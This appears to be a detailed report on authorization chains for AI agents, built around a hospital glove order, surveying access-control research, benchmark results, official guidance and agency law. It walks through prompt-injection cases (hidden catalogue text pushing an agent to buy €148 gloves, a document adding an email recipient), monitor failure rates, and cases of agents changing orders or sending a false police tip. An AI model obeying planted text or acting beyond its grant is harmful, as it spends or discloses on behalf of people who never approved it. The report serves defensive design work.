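Supporters of human approval can reply that these arguments apply only to asking for approval of everything. An organisation can require approval for rare steps that would be hard or impossible to undo, and use fixed rules for the rest. For the hospital, those steps might be a first order from a new supplier, a payment above €3,000 or any request to widen a grant. Janus, a system in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, works roughly like this. It applies standing rules first and passes only the remaining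 calls to an assistant that can consult the user.

The hospital could also ask Dana to approve a whole plan. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. Dana might approve a search of three catalogues followed by one order of 20 boxes for at most €3,000. Her agents would then have to ask her again only before departing from the plan.

A plan is harder to judge than a single order because Dana approves it before anyone knows what the search will find. Approving a vague plan amounts to approving a broad scope, while an overly exact plan sends the agent back to her for ordinary surprises such as a missing product. It is probably best for Dana to approve the limits at the start, then approve the final order only if it is large or unusual.

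The final approval should cover one exact operation. SUDP, another system in the survey, ties the user's consent to a standard description of the action, and a separate program holds the credentials and carries out only that action. An agent couldn't show Dana an order for 20 boxes and then send one for 200. The approval also needs its own expiry time. If the order waits in a queue overnight and the price rises, or Dana finds a pallet in the storeroom, the purchasing system should ask her again before sending it.

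## Does a valid chain stop an agent from doing the wrong thing?

An agent can have valid authority for an action that is still the wrong one to take. When the hospital's purchasing system receives a glove order, the authorization chain may be genuine, the order may be within its scope, and the order may be what Dana wanted. These claims need to be tested separately because evidence for one does little to support the others.

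| Claim | How the purchasing system can check it | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The chain is genuine | Verify the signatures, keys and issuer | A hijacked agent adds another agent's stolen credential |
| The action is within scope | Compare the order with the limits in the token | An agent places a €4,000 order under a €3,000 limit |
| The action is what Dana wanted | It has no direct way to check | An agent buys gloves that Dana would have rejected |

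### A valid order for the wrong gloves

Suppose Dana needs 20 boxes of nitrile gloves. At the €4.10 a box that the hospital usually pays, they would cost €82. The sourcing agent opens a seller's catalogue page that contains a line of white text on a white background, telling agents that hospitals must buy the premium nitrile gloves at €148 a box. The agent's model treats the line as an instruction, and the agent orders 20 boxes for €2,960. The purchasing system then finds that:

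- the hospital's authorization server signed the token, which is valid until 14:30
- the token names Dana as the subject and the sourcing agent as the current actor
- the sourcing agent has the right cryptographic key
- the order is for gloves, costs less than €3,000 and is the first under this grant

Every check passes, and the log correctly records that the sourcing agent placed the order for Dana, but it doesn't show that the seller's page prompted the choice.

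Surapani and colleagues explain this gap with two graphs. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and the provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. The catalogue belongs in both because the agent has permission to read it and its text is untrusted. They argue that a system should consult both graphs before each tool call. The delegation graph would show that the agent may spend €3,000 on gloves, and the provenance graph would show that the choice of premium gloves came from the seller's page.

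A source can supply evidence without having any authority. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a user lets an agent send a report to a partner's contact. A trusted directory lists the contact as Alice, which settles a choice the user has already permitted. A retrieved document then contains an instruction to copy in Bob, which would widen the permission. The seller's page is good evidence of the seller's prices but has no authority over what the hospital buys. Restricting the form of an answer doesn't solve the problem. If a source may answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft is approved for release, a "yes" can still lead the agent to release a confidential document.

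Confusing scope with correctness can lead to the wrong remedy. In Unit 42's test, the financial assistant used its own permission to buy shares, so narrowing the research assistant's grant would not have prevented the purchase. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System* nevertheless attributes the purchase to missing attenuation and describes the research assistant as having inherited access to the purchase tool.

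Even the claim that an action is within scope can mislead, because the limits in a token may be looser than the limits the user approved. Dana asked for 20 boxes, but the token has no field for quantity, so an order for 700 boxes at €4.10 would also pass. The survey states the requirement formally. Let *P* be the approved policy, *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it, and *E* the effects those controls allow. With a mapping *α* that expresses the effects in the policy's own terms, the controls preserve the policy when

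*α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧,

where ⟦*P*⟧ is everything the policy permits. A program can check this only if both the policy and the tools' effects have precise descriptions and the agent has no way around the controls. As with lists of scopes, the descriptions go out of date when a tool changes what it does but keeps its name.

### Tallam's three problems

Planted text is only one cause of such failures. Tallam (2026) argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that three problems would remain even if nobody could mislead a model with such text.

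In transitive delegation, authority passes through several agents. If every agent inherits all of Dana's permissions, each has more than it needs, but if each uses only its own account, they may be unable to finish the job. Tallam wants every agent's authority to be bounded, auditable and revocable, and treats the user's permission as necessary but not sufficient for what later agents do. Narrowing tokens at each hop meets much of this requirement. Tallam accepts that the token methods are feasible and says the remaining difficulty is combining them into a system that governs a whole workflow.

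Another is aggregation inference, in which an agent combines pieces of data that it may read separately into something nobody authorised. Given permitted sources *d*₁ to *d*ₙ and a result

*r* = *f*(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ),

permission to read every source does not establish permission to see *r*. Suppose a supplier may see how many gloves each ward orders, and may also see which wards treat infectious patients. A sudden rise in one ward's orders could then reveal an outbreak that the hospital has not announced.

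People who handle classified information have long known this problem as the mosaic effect. Agents make it harder because the function *f* is a neural network that nobody has formally specified, and because an agent may discover its sources as it works. Tallam cites an attack that split requests into subtasks that looked harmless but broke policy when combined. It succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved. A system can still record which sources contributed to a result and forbid combinations that someone has identified in advance.

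The remaining problem is temporal validity, since a permission may be valid when a job starts and not when the agent acts. A system can check permission at three points, each with a drawback:

| When the system checks | Drawback |
|---|---|
| At the start of the job | The agent may read data that has since become restricted |
| At each access | The job may stop halfway and leave work to undo |
| Before delivering the result | The agent may do work that nobody is allowed to see |

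The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* compares this to a known type of software flaw, in which a program checks a condition, then acts on the result after the condition has changed. It adds that a person who loses authority partway through a task stops, but an agent with no way to refer the matter to someone keeps going. Speed increases the harm. Parakhin estimates that agents working at the scale of AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs, could make nearly 600,000 unauthorised calls in 60 seconds.

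Correctly refusing access can also produce a wrong answer. In Tallam's main example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The retrieval agent can open most of the files but not a restricted workspace, which contains a memo about a further liability. Another agent summarises the retrieved files. The access controls have worked, but if the summary appears complete, the analyst will underestimate the risk. The system therefore has to tell the analyst that the summary leaves something out.

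Tallam also reports three faults in a business AI platform, none of which involved an attacker. When a gateway failed to restrict a user's session to one workspace, it fell back to a login that covered the whole platform. A separate interface reported that a user had entered a workspace even though the restriction had not taken effect. The platform also accepted valid credentials from add-on programs without checking how those programs were built. Engineers fixed the workspace faults by making the request fail whenever the restriction failed.

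These cases show that ordinary error handling can widen an agent's authority. They come from a single unnamed system, and Tallam does not claim they prove the theory. Tallam says all three gave someone more authority than intended, but the account of the add-on programs describes only an opening that an unverified program could have used, and does not report that any did.

### Checking each delegation against the user's intent

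Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, proposes a system that tries to check what the user wanted as well as what the agent may do. A central service signs every grant. It enforces narrower scopes, keeps a tamper-evident record of the chain and compares the description of each new subtask with the user's original goal. This intent check has three layers:

1. A word filter rejects descriptions that contain terms such as "exfiltrate".
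2. A small language classifier judges whether the subtask contradicts the user's goal.
3. If the classifier finds a contradiction, but the description contains an ordinary work term such as "verify" and no forbidden term, the system overrules the classifier.

The last layer prevents false refusals that arise because the classifier tends to misclassify a change of topic as a contradiction. But an attacker could easily exploit this layer, since adding "verify" to a harmful description could turn a correct refusal into an acceptance.

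Two further checks apply after the handover. One allows only listed calls to other services, and the other allows only listed types of output. Patil tested the system on DelegationBench v4, a set of 150 attacks and 366 legitimate steps modelled on US government work:

| Checks in use | Attacks blocked | Legitimate steps refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Intent, with the original classifier | 13.3% | 0% |
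| Permitted calls | 86.7% | 0% |
| Permitted output types | 13.3% | 0% |
| Permitted calls and output types | 100% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 0% |

The intent check didn't improve the final score, but it stopped 20 of the 150 attacks earlier, before the agent received a token. Patil also trained the classifier on 190 examples of government delegation, which raised its detection rate on such examples from 1.7% to 88.3%. The higher figure comes from repeatedly training on part of the examples and testing on the rest, so it isn't comparable with the scores in the table. The trained classifier also wrongly flagged 12.3% of legitimate descriptions before the final layer corrected the errors. The intent check missed 20 of 23 carefully paraphrased attacks.

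Patil wrote both the system and the benchmark, and acknowledges designing each attack category so that one of the checks could catch it. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle attacks designed by someone else. The paper also reports that an "independent red team" failed to get any of 45 attacks through, but it identifies no outside testers. Patil has published the code and scenarios, but the paper reports no replication by other researchers. A separate automated check explored about 2.7 million states of the design and found no rule violations, though it did not cover the intent rule. This supports the logic of the design but does not show that the software implements it correctly. All the guarantees fail if an attacker takes over the central service.

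The €2,960 glove order would probably pass all three checks. The laptop agent delegates the job before the sourcing agent reads the catalogue, so the intent check is applied only to an innocent request to buy gloves. Placing an order is a permitted call, and an order confirmation is a permitted output. Patil concedes that the system can't detect harmful use of a permitted call or biased content in a permitted type of output.

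### Forbidding combinations of actions

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) concentrates on what an agent has already done and mostly leaves aside what the user meant. Each session has a signed record of its permissions, limits and past actions. A gateway outside the model checks every tool call against that record and refuses any that would complete a forbidden combination. For example, an agent might have permission to read confidential documents and to send outside email, but not to do both in one session.

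A scope in this system has four parts: resources *R*, types of action *A*, classes of data *D* and forbidden pairs of actions *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the giver's scope with the scope of the receiver's role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The receiver keeps only the permissions that both scopes allow, while prohibitions accumulate. Forbidding longer sequences of actions covers indirect attacks, such as copying a document to a shared folder before sending it. The user's task also comes with a declared list of relevant actions and resources, which is fixed before the model starts.

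Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a prohibited outcome, provided that the list of forbidden pairs covers every such outcome and the gateway decides on one request at a time. The proof also assumes that each prohibited outcome requires at least two types of action and that attackers cannot compromise the gateway.

The tests used three public collections of attacks written by other researchers: AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which the AgentCap tests also used, and Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent. For the AgentDojo results below, Muruaga inserted the harmful call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on whether a model would have followed the instructions in the planted text.

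| Attack | Succeeded without the system | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench: stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |
| Agent Security Bench: disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |

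The system stops data theft that takes several steps, but most direct harm gets through because it takes only one permitted action. The protection against theft also depends heavily on the list of forbidden pairs. Removing one pair raised the success rate of data theft on InjecAgent from 0% to 39.9%.

The agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks with the gateway in place. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran 949 AgentDojo combinations of a user's task and a planted attack, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving high-impact actions. In the banking tasks, it fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. These figures measure task completion, so they don't show how many legitimate actions the gateway wrongly refused.

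Muruaga wrote the rules for each collection and corrected unworkable ones before the final runs, so the rules were partly fitted to the tests. Muruaga also designed 23 more attacks against the system. Only one prohibited variant succeeded, stealing data by reading it in one session and sending it in another. The paper reports no replication by outside researchers, but the code and data are public.

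Muruaga's comparison with Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, weakens the case for tracking a session's history. With hand-written policies, Progent also reduced successful AgentDojo attacks to zero, and agents using it completed slightly more tasks, though Muruaga considers that difference too small to matter. Tracking history may help against other attacks, but these results don't show that it works better than well-written rules for individual calls.

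A ban on reading confidential data and then writing to an outside company would keep the hospital's contract price from the supplier. It would also block the glove order, because the sourcing agent has to read the contract and contact the supplier. The system allows an exception when the declared task requires both actions, but the exception removes the protection Dana needs for this order. Muruaga's design does not address the overpriced purchase, because it is not meant to stop an agent from making a poor choice within its scope.

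### Labelling data and controlling where it goes

Information-flow control replaces a ban on two types of action with rules about particular pieces of data. Each value has a label that states who may receive it and whether it came from a trusted source. When a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, the usual rule is

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

and *z* counts as trusted only if *x* and *y* both do. Suppose only the hospital may read its contract price, while anyone may read the seller's price. A message comparing the two may then go only to the hospital. Rewording the price would not get it past this check, because the label depends on where the information came from.

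This is difficult with language models, since any word in an answer might depend on anything the model has read. CaMeL, one of the systems in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, addresses the problem by separating the planning of a task from the processing of its data. Applied to the glove order, the method could work like this:

1. A planning component reads Dana's request but not the catalogue. It writes a plan to collect offers, choose the cheapest suitable gloves and order 20 boxes.
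2. A separate component reads the catalogue and extracts product names, prices and stock levels.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan and records which values each new value depends on.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks whether the policy allows those values to be used there and sent to that recipient.

The hidden line about premium gloves can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never sees it. But the seller can still supply false data. If the page lists the ordinary gloves as unsuitable for hospitals, the plan may correctly select the premium ones and produce the same €2,960 order.

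A rule that untrusted data must never influence a purchase would prevent this, but the agent could then buy nothing, because every price comes from a seller. These systems therefore need exceptions, and their protection is limited by how well those exceptions are designed. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification lets restricted data go to a new recipient. The hospital might endorse a product only if it appears on an approved list, and declassify the quantity and delivery address for the chosen supplier.

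Labels also have to stay with the data at each handover. An extension called multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels, so that one agent's data doesn't reach the next agent's planner as an instruction. Another system, GAAP, keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, which addresses the kind of split that Bounded Agents didn't stop. Once the hospital's data reaches the supplier, however, the label works only if the supplier's systems recognise and enforce it.

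Muruaga compared Bounded Agents with a simulation of simplified information-flow control, modelled on a system called SEAgent. The simulation tracked the most sensitive data used in a session and blocked later transfers to outside recipients. On InjecAgent, 1.7% of attempted data thefts succeeded against the simulated control and none succeeded against Bounded Agents. On Agent Security Bench, the simulated control let through 60% of stealthy attacks and 60% of disruptive ones, while Bounded Agents let through 30% of stealthy attacks and no disruptive ones. The comparison favours Muruaga's own system, because the simulation left out SEAgent's full map of data flows, and SEAgent's developers report no successful thefts. The comparison also did not measure how many legitimate tasks each method blocked.

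InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks succeeded at almost the same rate under both methods, 59.2% with the simulated labels and 60.4% with Bounded Agents. Tracking past actions or labelling sensitive data doesn't help much when the harm takes only one permitted step.

Ordinary labels do not solve the aggregation problem either. If the supplier may read both the wards' glove orders and the list of wards that treat infectious patients, the labelling rule lets it read any combination of them. Someone has to add a rule that restricts the combination more than either source. PCAS traces each action back to the messages and results that led to it and can enforce rules about those dependencies, but someone must still identify the dangerous combination beforehand. According to Tallam, PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models.

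### Can permissions govern a probabilistic system?

A language model can respond differently to the same request, and its actions depend on text nobody has seen in advance. Permissions list what an agent may do, but they can't determine which permitted action it will choose. Any check on that choice has to interpret language, so the check is uncertain too. Patil gives the example of an agent asked to "review historical decision patterns for consistency", which could be quality control or an attempt to work out how to get a false claim approved. Patil argues that no fixed method can classify all such requests without error unless users write in a restricted formal language. The support for this is an analogy with a theorem about computer programs and eight ambiguous examples, which make the claim plausible but don't prove it.

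Muruaga replies that the harm from a misled model depends on what it has authority to do. An agent with no access to email can't send documents by email, whatever it reads. This matters because planted text still misleads models. Muruaga cites a competition with 272,000 attacks, which succeeded against all 13 leading models at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, but a spending limit would still apply to the successful attempt.

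The reply is right that the damage is bounded, but the bound can be loose. Dana's €3,000 limit allowed a purchase that cost €2,878 more than the one she wanted. A €100 limit would have reduced the possible overspend to €18, though the agent would have had to ask her again if prices rose sharply. The bound also applies to only one grant, so if Dana places an order every day and the catalogue page stays the same, the hospital could lose a similar amount each time.

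Patil calculates that an attacker who evades any one of SentinelAgent's rules can perform at most one of 11 possible actions. This bound doesn't measure harm, and the one remaining action could be the payment or message that matters most. It may offer little reassurance about disclosure, since one permitted message can give away the contract price.

Having another model check each action is not a reliable substitute for firm limits. Tallam cites an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, a coding agent. In deliberately ambiguous cases, the system failed to stop 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the checker because they were file edits. A limit enforced by ordinary software would also fail if the agent could bypass it.

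Permissions can therefore limit the size and kind of mistake an agent makes, and they work best when they allow little more than the task needs. They are more useful when they cover the details of an action as well as its type. The hospital could refuse any glove price more than 20% above its last contract, which would cap the price at €4.92 a box and block the €148 gloves without judging anyone's intent. The agent could still order small gloves for a ward that needs large ones, because Dana's grant doesn't mention size.

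## Who makes the rules, and who answers for what an agent does?

Permissions can keep a loss small, but someone still has to bear it. If the hospital receives 200 boxes of gloves after Dana asked for 20, the hospital and the supplier may disagree about who pays for the other 180. Contracts and older law still largely decide that. The official guidance of 2026 mostly covers how organisations should identify and control their agents, and little of it is binding.

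### What NIST has asked for

Booth and colleagues wrote their February 2026 concept paper to plan a demonstration project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. They invited comments and set no requirements. Several of their questions concern responsibility, including how to tie an agent's identity to a person's, how to protect an agent's logs from tampering, and how to achieve non-repudiation, which means that nobody can later credibly deny an action they took or authorised.

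Booth and colleagues limited the project to agents inside organisations, where administrators can see and control more of what happens. Their examples were office work, security monitoring and software development. They excluded "external agents from untrusted sources" from the first stage, but said later stages could cover public-facing agents and individuals' agents. Dana's laptop agent and the sourcing agent fit the original scope. The supplier's ordering agent might fit if the two organisations have an agreement, since the project doesn't define "untrusted". A shopper's phone agent that contacts an unfamiliar shop is clearly outside the scope.

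This is a sensible place to start, because one organisation can issue all the identities and enforce all the rules, but it postpones the cases where no single organisation can do so. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, the centre outlined a demonstration in September 2026 for teams that develop and run software, which is again mostly internal work.

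The scope widened in October. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post written with three co-authors, set out ten principles for enterprise and consumer agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that more than 600 responses to the concept paper helped shape them. In its summary, the principles call for:

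- an identity for each agent, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it
- minimal, temporary access that someone can revoke
- human involvement when the stakes rise
- a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to attempt
- a record of its actions that the agent cannot alter

NIST wants organisations to apply these principles in proportion to risk, and treats several of them together as a defence against the confused deputy problem. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. The project should eventually produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. Following such guides is voluntary, but a customer can require it in a contract.

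### How binding is the other official guidance?

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Commentators disagree about whether it is binding. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, says that knowing what an agent can reach is now "a named federal security requirement". Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* says that neither this guide nor NIST's project binds most teams. Both pieces come from companies that sell security or access-control products. Zuplo's reading is more likely to be right for a private hospital, since guidance creates a legal duty only if a law, regulator or contract adopts it.

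Voluntary guidance can still affect what organisations do. Zuplo expects companies to ask for these controls in security reviews by the end of 2026. Auditors can also ask for evidence of them under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A supplier may therefore have to adopt these controls to win the hospital's business.

Victims of other organisations' agents get less help. In mid-October, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. According to the article, none of the organisations harmed in recent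 incidents, including Hugging Face, was training or testing such an agent at the time. The article adds that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network, but not identities and OAuth grants, the records a victim would need to find out whose access an intruder used.

### China's three kinds of decision

China's regulators have gone further in stating who should decide what. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued Implementation Opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides an unofficial English translation. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for users, decisions that need a user's authorization and decisions that agents may make alone. They don't say which decisions belong in which group. For the glove order, the hospital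 might divide them like this:

| Kind of decision | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Reserved for the user | Raising the spending limit |
| Needs the user's authorization | Placing an order |
| Left to the agent | Searching catalogues and comparing prices |

An authorization chain can enforce the first group by leaving those powers out of every grant, and it can represent the second well because a grant is a record of authorization. The third is harder because the Opinions give users the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, yet an agent may finish an action before its user hears of it. To make that final say meaningful, the system must either delay the action or be able to undo it. The Opinions also do not specify whether the "user" is Dana or the hospital, which may want different things.

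The Opinions are more policy directions than finished rules. They tell officials to "explore" agent registration platforms and to support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where organisations may use agents, and may require official filing, testing and product recalls. Lower-risk uses such as office work are to rely more on self-assessment and platform rules. The passage on decisions sets no penalty or starting date. China's separate rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, but that date does not apply to the Opinions.

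Hospital purchasing could fall into either category. It is office work, but it takes place in healthcare, and an agent that orders the wrong gloves can affect patients. Officials would have to decide which category applies before the hospital could know what the policy required.

### What industry groups add

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved *Agentic Identity and Access Management* in March 2026. The guidance separates an agent's own rights from those it exercises for someone else. The sourcing agent may need its own permission to read the public glove catalogue, but it should spend money only with permission from Dana or another buyer. If logs record the two kinds of rights separately, an investigator can tell whether the agent used Dana's authority or its own.

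The coalition also wants organisations to "prove control on demand" by reconstructing which agents existed, what each was allowed to do, which delegations it held and what it did. If the hospital updates the sourcing agent in June and a dispute about a May order begins in August, it needs to know which version placed the order, so storing tokens isn't enough. For higher-risk work, the coalition would bind the agent's identity to a signed description of its code and check that the running software matches. By default, unknown agents from other organisations should get only restricted access, such as read-only permission.

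OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, recommends "least agency" in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. This means giving a system no more autonomy than the task needs. Some tasks may not need an agent at all. If the hospital buys the same gloves every month, an ordinary program with a fixed supplier and quantity could order them, and text planted in a catalogue would not affect the order because the program doesn't use a model.

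The OpenID Foundation concentrates on trust between organisations. In its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), one of its community groups argues that tokens can't establish which issuers deserve trust, and that manual lists of approved keys won't work for a large number of organisations. It proposes that a trusted authority sign information about each organisation's keys and the claims it may make. A supplier would refuse access if it couldn't verify the signatures. The group's example is OpenID Federation, one of the foundation's own standards, so the group isn't a neutral judge of the options.

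The group also asks NIST to recommend maximum token lifetimes, measured in minutes for most agent tasks. Its members reported seeing tokens valid for four months stored for agents to use, but did not name the organisations or say how common the practice is.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its grant?

None of this guidance settles a claim for 180 unwanted boxes, but the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, is a useful starting point. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of the American rules. The law in Dana's country may differ, but the same questions would arise.

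The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense and can't owe duties or pay damages. But the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most states have adopted, allows two programs to form a contract between their users even if no person reviewed its terms. The sourcing and ordering agents could therefore commit the hospital and the supplier to a sale while Dana was away.

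Suppose the hospital sends order 4471 for 20 boxes of gloves, and the supplier's ordering agent changes it to 200. At €4.10 a box, the bill rises from €82 to €820. The supplier chose to use the agent, so it would ordinarily answer for the change, although the hospital might still have to pay for any extra gloves it kept and used. The supplier could not escape responsibility by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned misleading information rather than a purchase.

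The answer changes if the hospital's side makes the mistake. Suppose the sourcing agent sends an order for 200 boxes, and the hospital's systems approve it despite Dana's instructions. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an act can bind a principal that never authorised it if the other party reasonably believed, because of something the principal said or did, that the act was authorised. The doctrine concerns legal agents, so a court might apply it to the sourcing agent by analogy, or treat the order as the hospital's own. Either way, a grant signed by the hospital would give the supplier good reason to rely on the order.

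What the hospital discloses therefore affects who bears the loss. If the grant states a limit of 20 boxes, the supplier can't reasonably rely on an order for 200. Keeping the limit private protects the hospital's bargaining position, but the hospital may then be unable to hold the supplier to that limit. The hospital could disclose a quantity limit on an individual order and keep Dana's total budget private, since the limit reveals less.

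An agent's own claim to have authority doesn't create apparent authority, because the belief that the agent has authority must come from the principal. A message from the sourcing agent saying "the hospital has approved this" should carry little weight without the hospital's signature. A stolen signing key is a harder case, because the hospital didn't create the false grant, but a court might ask whether its carelessness allowed someone else to.

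The rules on sub-agents matter if the platform company has agreed to buy on the hospital's behalf. A sub-agent is a person or company that an agent appoints to do part of the work the agent has accepted. Under the Restatement, the appointing agent is responsible to the original principal for the sub-agent's conduct. If the platform hired a specialist buying company and that company ordered the wrong gloves, the platform would be responsible to the hospital, though a contract might limit the amount it owed.

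The supplier is usually not a sub-agent, even though its software is the last hop in Dana's chain. It sells gloves for its own profit and has not agreed to represent the hospital. An authorization chain records access, and some of its hops may involve no legal agency.

| Party | When it is most likely to bear the loss | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | She knowingly broke the hospital's purchasing rules | She was acting for the hospital within her job |
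| Hospital | It signed the order or led the supplier to rely on it | The supplier knew the order exceeded a limit |
| Platform | Its agent misread the request, or it mixed up two tenants | The contract excludes or caps the claim |
| Supplier | Its ordering agent changed the order | The hospital approved the change |
| Developer | A defect in its software caused the loss | The operator misconfigured the software |

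More than one party may be at fault. If the hospital's server issued a token that opened every delivery address and the ordering agent read them all, the agent stayed within the token's scope. But the supplier may still have broken a contract that allowed it to use only one address, because technical permission isn't necessarily legal permission.

A claim against a developer is often difficult, because the hospital may have no contract with the developer and would need to show that a defect caused the loss. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market from December 2026, help individuals who suffer injury, property damage or data loss, but would not entitle a hospital to compensation for buying too many gloves.

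### Passing on responsibility with authority

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation should transfer responsibility and accountability along with authority. They worry that in a long chain, each participant can blame the next. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a human principal for renewed authority.

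The supplier could be such a point. Before its ordering agent accepted the job, the supplier would agree to cover any error by that agent or by other agents it used. The signed acknowledgment that Prasad and colleagues propose could record this agreement. Since software has no money, the company behind it has to make the promise, and a company with few assets might need insurance. The supplier should also be free to refuse, because otherwise a large platform could require every small supplier to accept liability for faults in the platform's own agents.

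A person can also be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Dana would be in that position if the hospital made her approve 200 requests a day and then blamed her for missing one bad order. If she is to answer for her approvals, she needs enough time and information to recognise a bad order and refuse it.

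### What a signed chain proves in a dispute

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed the statement, and that the statement hasn't changed since. If there are reliable records of who controlled the key, the signature is strong evidence against the signer. For example, if the supplier holds a grant for 200 boxes signed by the hospital's server, the hospital can't easily claim that it approved only 20. A token signed by the same server is weaker evidence in the hospital's favour, because the hospital made it. To prove what the supplier agreed to, the hospital needs the supplier's signature.

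| Disputed point | What a signed chain can show | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Did the hospital authorise the order? | Its server signed a grant with these limits | Records of who controlled the signing key |
| Did Dana understand the grant? | Almost nothing | The exact screen she saw and how long she had to read it |
| What did the agent order? | What it was allowed to order | The signed order and the supplier's log |
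| Why did the agent choose it? | Almost nothing | The text it read and the tool calls it made |
| What did the supplier deliver? | Nothing | Delivery records and a count of the boxes |

Dana's understanding may matter less to the supplier than to the hospital that employs her. A business that receives a clear order can generally rely on it, whatever the buyer privately meant. For the hospital, her understanding helps determine whether she was careless or the approval screen was misleading. In a consumer purchase, a court might also ask whether the shop or the agent's provider had explained the grant fairly.

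A chain can also make a bad action look authorised. In a passage Zuplo quotes, the six agencies warn that a confused deputy with too much access produces "audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection". Impersonation creates the same problem more simply. The OpenID Foundation's members report that insurers let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, and a signature added later cannot show whether a person or an agent made a particular decision.

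The agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence too. TechRadar's article recommends treating it as a claim and relying on logs that the receiving system creates and keeps out of the agent's reach. In the gloves example, the purchasing system should record the order it received, whatever the sourcing agent says it sent.

Those logs have to last much longer than the tokens. The same article reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days. A glove token expires in 30 minutes, but an argument about an invoice may begin months later. By then the hospital may have replaced its signing keys, so it has to keep the old public keys and the scope definitions as well as the log. Keeping everything forever would create a privacy risk, since the records show what staff bought and which agents they used.

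### Should common formats be mandatory?

The argument for a mandatory format is that it would make requests easier to trace through a chain of agents. The OpenID Foundation's group says that existing tokens don't clearly represent a request that passes from a person through three agents. The service that receives it may see only the last agent. A supplier with 50 hospital customers might have to handle several incompatible ways of recording the missing steps, and a court or auditor would need an expert to interpret each one. With a common format, the supplier could use the same software to check every hospital's orders.

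Voluntary adoption may also be too slow. The group reports that companies give their identity teams days to connect agents, and that the teams reuse old keys because that is quickest. Zuplo cites a 2026 analysis by the security company Kiteworks, which found that 63% of organisations could not enforce limits on what agents used their access for, and 60% could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent. Kiteworks sells products in this area, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. A company can save money by skipping these controls and leave others to bear the cost, which is a common reason for regulation.

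The case against a legal requirement is that nobody yet knows which format to require. The drafts for recording chains are new, and one contains a rule for joining hops that its own example would fail. The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance recommends a short-lived identity for each agent in one place and an identity that lasts the agent's whole life in another. The two can be compatible if a lasting name comes with short-lived credentials, but a legal rule would have to specify that. Once companies had built their systems to a mandatory design, correcting a mistake in it would be expensive.

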